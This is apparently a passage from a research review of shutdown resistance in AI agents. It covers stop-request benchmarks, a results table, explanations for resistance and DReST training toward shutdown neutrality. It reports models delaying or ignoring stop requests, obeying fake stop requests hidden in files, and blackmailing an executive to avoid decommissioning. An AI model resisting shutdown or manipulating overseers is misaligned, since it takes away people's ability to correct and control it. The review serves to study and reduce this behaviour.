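Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 episodes. A warning that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it raised this to 84%. When the prompt also said that the shutdown took precedence over the task and explained how to comply, the rate was 100%.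 It stayed at 100% when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with these clearer instructions, in 500 samples each.

Even after a thousand episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would matter for a system that millions of people use. The DeepMind researchers accept that resistance could reappear with more samples or in a modified environment.

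### Stop requests during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, and added a request to stop. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request and ten positions. A model failed if it postponed or refused the shutdown or carried on with the task.

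An agent can't always tell whether a stop request comes from its operator or an attacker, so Biyani and colleagues gave the models a tool that checked the request's signature. In a smaller test without the tool, they collected 300 responses per model on each benchmark. In another test, they hid 32 fake requests per model in files and query results that the agent read while working, so stopping was the wrong response.

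| Model | Terminal-Bench 2, with signature check: failed to stop | Terminal-Bench 2, without the check: failed to stop | SWE-chat, with signature check: failed to stop | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
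| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when asked, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 fake requests. Without the signature check, Fable 5 and Qwen often ignored genuine requests and almost never obeyed fake ones. A low rate of resistance can therefore mean that a model obeys fake requests as well as genuine ones.

In the test without the signature check, 77% of the failures were cases where the model kept working without refusing to stop. With the check, some models verified that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat but only 11% on Terminal-Bench.

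The rates with a signature check are far below those in the Palisade study, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and definitions of resistance differ. In the benchmark tests, Biyani and colleagues also didn't let agents act on their environment or give them any way to prevent a request from arriving, so the tests wouldn't detect an agent that manipulates its operator into never making one.

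Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the episodes where it failed to comply at once. With the advance warning, there were fewer such failures, but the share was 89%. The developers' conversations in SWE-chat look more natural than benchmark transcripts. Two language models acting as judges scored how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat conversations averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), while the benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher.

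### Four explanations

One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains models to finish tasks. A rollout that stops early usually gets no reward, so training strengthens behaviors that get past obstacles, and the model may treat a shutdown message as another obstacle. Consistent with this, all three models in the DeepMind control experiment complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, models said that the task came first in 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the dataset. In some others, they said that the work was nearly finished.

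But the user had also asked the models to finish the task, so a model that only follows instructions would also have a reason to continue. Linking this behavior to reinforcement learning would require comparing the same model before and after such training. Perez and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026), models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. However, the models were answering a questionnaire, and their training rewarded responses that people liked rather than completed tasks.

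The evidence for unclear instructions is stronger, because researchers changed the wording and compliance changed with it. Uncertainty about who sent the request also contributes. The signature check lowered the failure rate in most comparisons, and in 39% of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench, the model said the request looked suspicious. Unclear wording doesn't easily explain why most models in the Palisade study resisted more when the instruction was moved to the system prompt, which should have made its priority clearer. Uncertainty about the sender also can't explain cases where a model verified the request and still carried on.

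A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would keep them from their goal, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful step that would help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the model needs only to notice that this shutdown would stop this task, which doesn't imply a general drive to preserve itself. Models would comply with a clear instruction under either account, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. A better test would use situations that the instructions don't cover.

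A third explanation is that models imitate human writing, in which people and fictional machines try to survive. Researchers at the University of California found that models also acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models were in the scenario. A model's effort to finish its own task does not easily explain this. The researchers suggested that models may have learned it from human data, where people protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). The DeepMind result is some evidence against imitation, since a humanlike fear of death should have made Gemini less willing to comply when the prompt said that it would be wiped.

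*The Law of Stop* also cites an Anthropic study in which models in a simulated company faced decommissioning. Leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The paper cautions that such dilemmas are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often models behave this way in real use.

Finally, resistance could be a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning data, as with the sets of about 150 examples that Ye and colleagues searched for. They tested for shutdown resistance with 80 single messages, most of which announced a shutdown, pause or replacement. A judge looked for responses that argued for staying on, bargained, or tried to delay the decision. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored below 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

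Ye and colleagues later examined 64 of their datasets. They had selected only eight for resistance to shutdown, but about two-thirds of the 64 increased it. The increase is less alarming than it sounds because the original model often answered messages about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. The researchers think that fine-tuning on almost anything made the model more willing to engage with the topic, and some of its answers then argued for staying on. They have since released a new version of the collection with refined tests. Because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, it shows that a model can learn to argue against shutdown without reinforcement learning. The model had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show that it would act on the argument.

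These explanations are compatible. Clear instructions remove most of the resistance in the mathematics experiments, but that doesn't explain why a model continues when instructions are ambiguous. Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used a single task in which resistance did no harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He considers this too little evidence to conclude that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions could cause a catastrophe.

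### Interruptions in training and interruptions in the prompt

The results on safe interruptibility concern stops that actually happen during training, whereas the tests above describe a shutdown in the prompt of a model that has finished training.

If no supervisor ever stopped a rollout during a model's training, then masking, weighting, discarding or truncating stopped runs would all give the same updates as ordinary returns, so the choice between these methods couldn't explain how the model responds when it first reads about a shutdown. Training might still have taught it to push past obstacles, and it might still conclude from the prompt that it needs to keep running to finish.

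Conversely, a model trained with ordinary returns might learn to avoid one monitor that often blocked its commands, yet stop at once when a user asks. Its training would not meet the 2016 definition, but the model would pass the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

The length limit on rollouts may connect the two kinds of interruption, because a model that scores zero for unfinished rollouts learns to finish in time. One of the six requests told the model that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately. Without the signature check, this request produced the most failures on both benchmarks, 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 1% and 3% for a request attributed to a human overseer. Kimi responded to the budget warning, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A model trained under a strict limit could well react this way, but so could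 a model that misread the warning as a deadline, and the study didn't examine how the models had been trained.

### Training a model to be neutral about shutdown

One proposal is to give agents preferences only between runs of the same length. Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple gridworld agents. It does train for the situation in the prompt, where the agent knows it can delay the shutdown.

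The reward function is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent faces the same situation several times, 32 in the main experiments, without any memory of its earlier runs. In run i, it collects coins worth c and receives

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here m is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

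Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press a button that delays the shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. Either choice gives c/m = 1, so a longer run does not by itself increase the reward. The other factor penalizes repeating the same run length. With λ = 0.9, an agent that always presses the button averages a reward of 0.50 over 32 runs, while one that presses it at random half the time averages 1.02. Thornley and colleagues proved that under the best policy for this reward, the agent chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

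*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied DReST to neural networks. In gridworlds that the agents had not seen before, agents trained with PPO or A2C on an ordinary reward always chose the same length in a given grid. Agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 on a measure of how evenly they chose between two lengths, where 1 is an even split. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than the ordinary agents did, although they did worse than those agents on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly reduced overfitting.

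They also fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice questions that described such grids. In 1,000 new questions, the model trained with DReST chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, whereas a model trained on the ordinary reward always chose the long one. They then offered the models a way to delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model took it in 91 of 100 questions and the DReST model in 47. The DReST result is ambiguous, because a model that had only learned to answer at random would also choose to delay shutdown about half the time.

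An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives better evidence. It tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on choices where influencing the shutdown meant giving something up. In one example, a speech scores 4 if the shutdown comes early (60% probability) and 9 if it comes late. The model can spend effort to reduce the probability of an early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Spending the effort raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score would do it. A model that is neutral about the time of shutdown would not, because the effort lowers the score for either time.

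| Model | Average probability of paying, before DReST | After DReST | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

Both averages ended well below one half, so random answering can't explain them. On the control questions, however, Llama had developed a tendency to avoid influencing the shutdown even when doing so would have improved the score for both times, so it may have learned to avoid that option regardless of its effect on the score. Qwen chose sensibly on those questions.

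The models in these experiments only picked answers from a list, and Cullen and colleagues leave agents that use tools to future work. They also measure performance separately for each run length, which hides a loss in overall performance. In the example with two coins, a neutral agent collects 3 per run on average, whereas one that always delays the shutdown collects 4. Thorstad objects to technical solutions like this because they reduce performance, and he wants better evidence of shutdown resistance before developers accept that loss. Thornley answers that in less predictable settings such an agent would still work well, acting as though it couldn't affect when the shutdown comes, but nobody has demonstrated this experimentally.

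DReST depends on fresh samples, which its developers don't discuss. The factor a is based on the agent's own earlier choices, so the reward for a run depends on which version of the model made them. Suppose the current model picks each length half the time, but the stored runs come from an older version that picked the long one 90% of the time. With λ = 0.9, the average reward in the seventeenth run is 0.51 for a long run and 1.98 for a short one, whereas fresh samples would give 1.02 for both. Training on the stored rewards would therefore push a neutral model towards short runs. An importance weight on the current choice corrects for how often each length appears, but not for the reward, which still reflects the old model's earlier choices.

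Small mismatches seem tolerable. Cullen and colleagues updated the language model eight times during each set of 32 runs, so the counts mixed choices from slightly different versions of the model, and it still ended up close to an even split. Fresh samples would also correct an overshoot, because a model that picks too many short runs soon earns less reward for them. Large amounts of replay or long delays would be riskier.

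Davaripour tried to change Qwen3.5-0.8B's shutdown responses without training, by adjusting its internal activations as it answered. This changed only four answers from continuing to stopping, across 136 scenarios, each with two answer orders.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained copies of one model with interruptions handled in different ways and then tested how the copies respond to a shutdown. Comparing released models can't replace that experiment, because those models also differ in their pretraining data, tasks, graders and instructions.

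Such an experiment could start from one model and one set of long tasks with tools, where a monitor stops some rollouts and a slower method avoids being stopped. One copy of the model would get a score of zero for every stopped run, another would treat the stops as truncations, and a control copy would train without any stops. The researchers could then remove the monitor and see which copies still use the slower method, which is the question the theorems address. They could also give all the copies the requests from *ShutdownMod* on tasks unrelated to the monitor.

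If rewards for finishing tasks cause the resistance, the three copies should resist such requests about equally often. If a model generalizes from being stopped, the copy that received zero reward for stopped runs should resist more than the other two. Repeating the experiment with fresh and stale samples would show whether the age of the data matters. The starting model would also need to use the slower method fairly often before training, or training would have nothing to reinforce.
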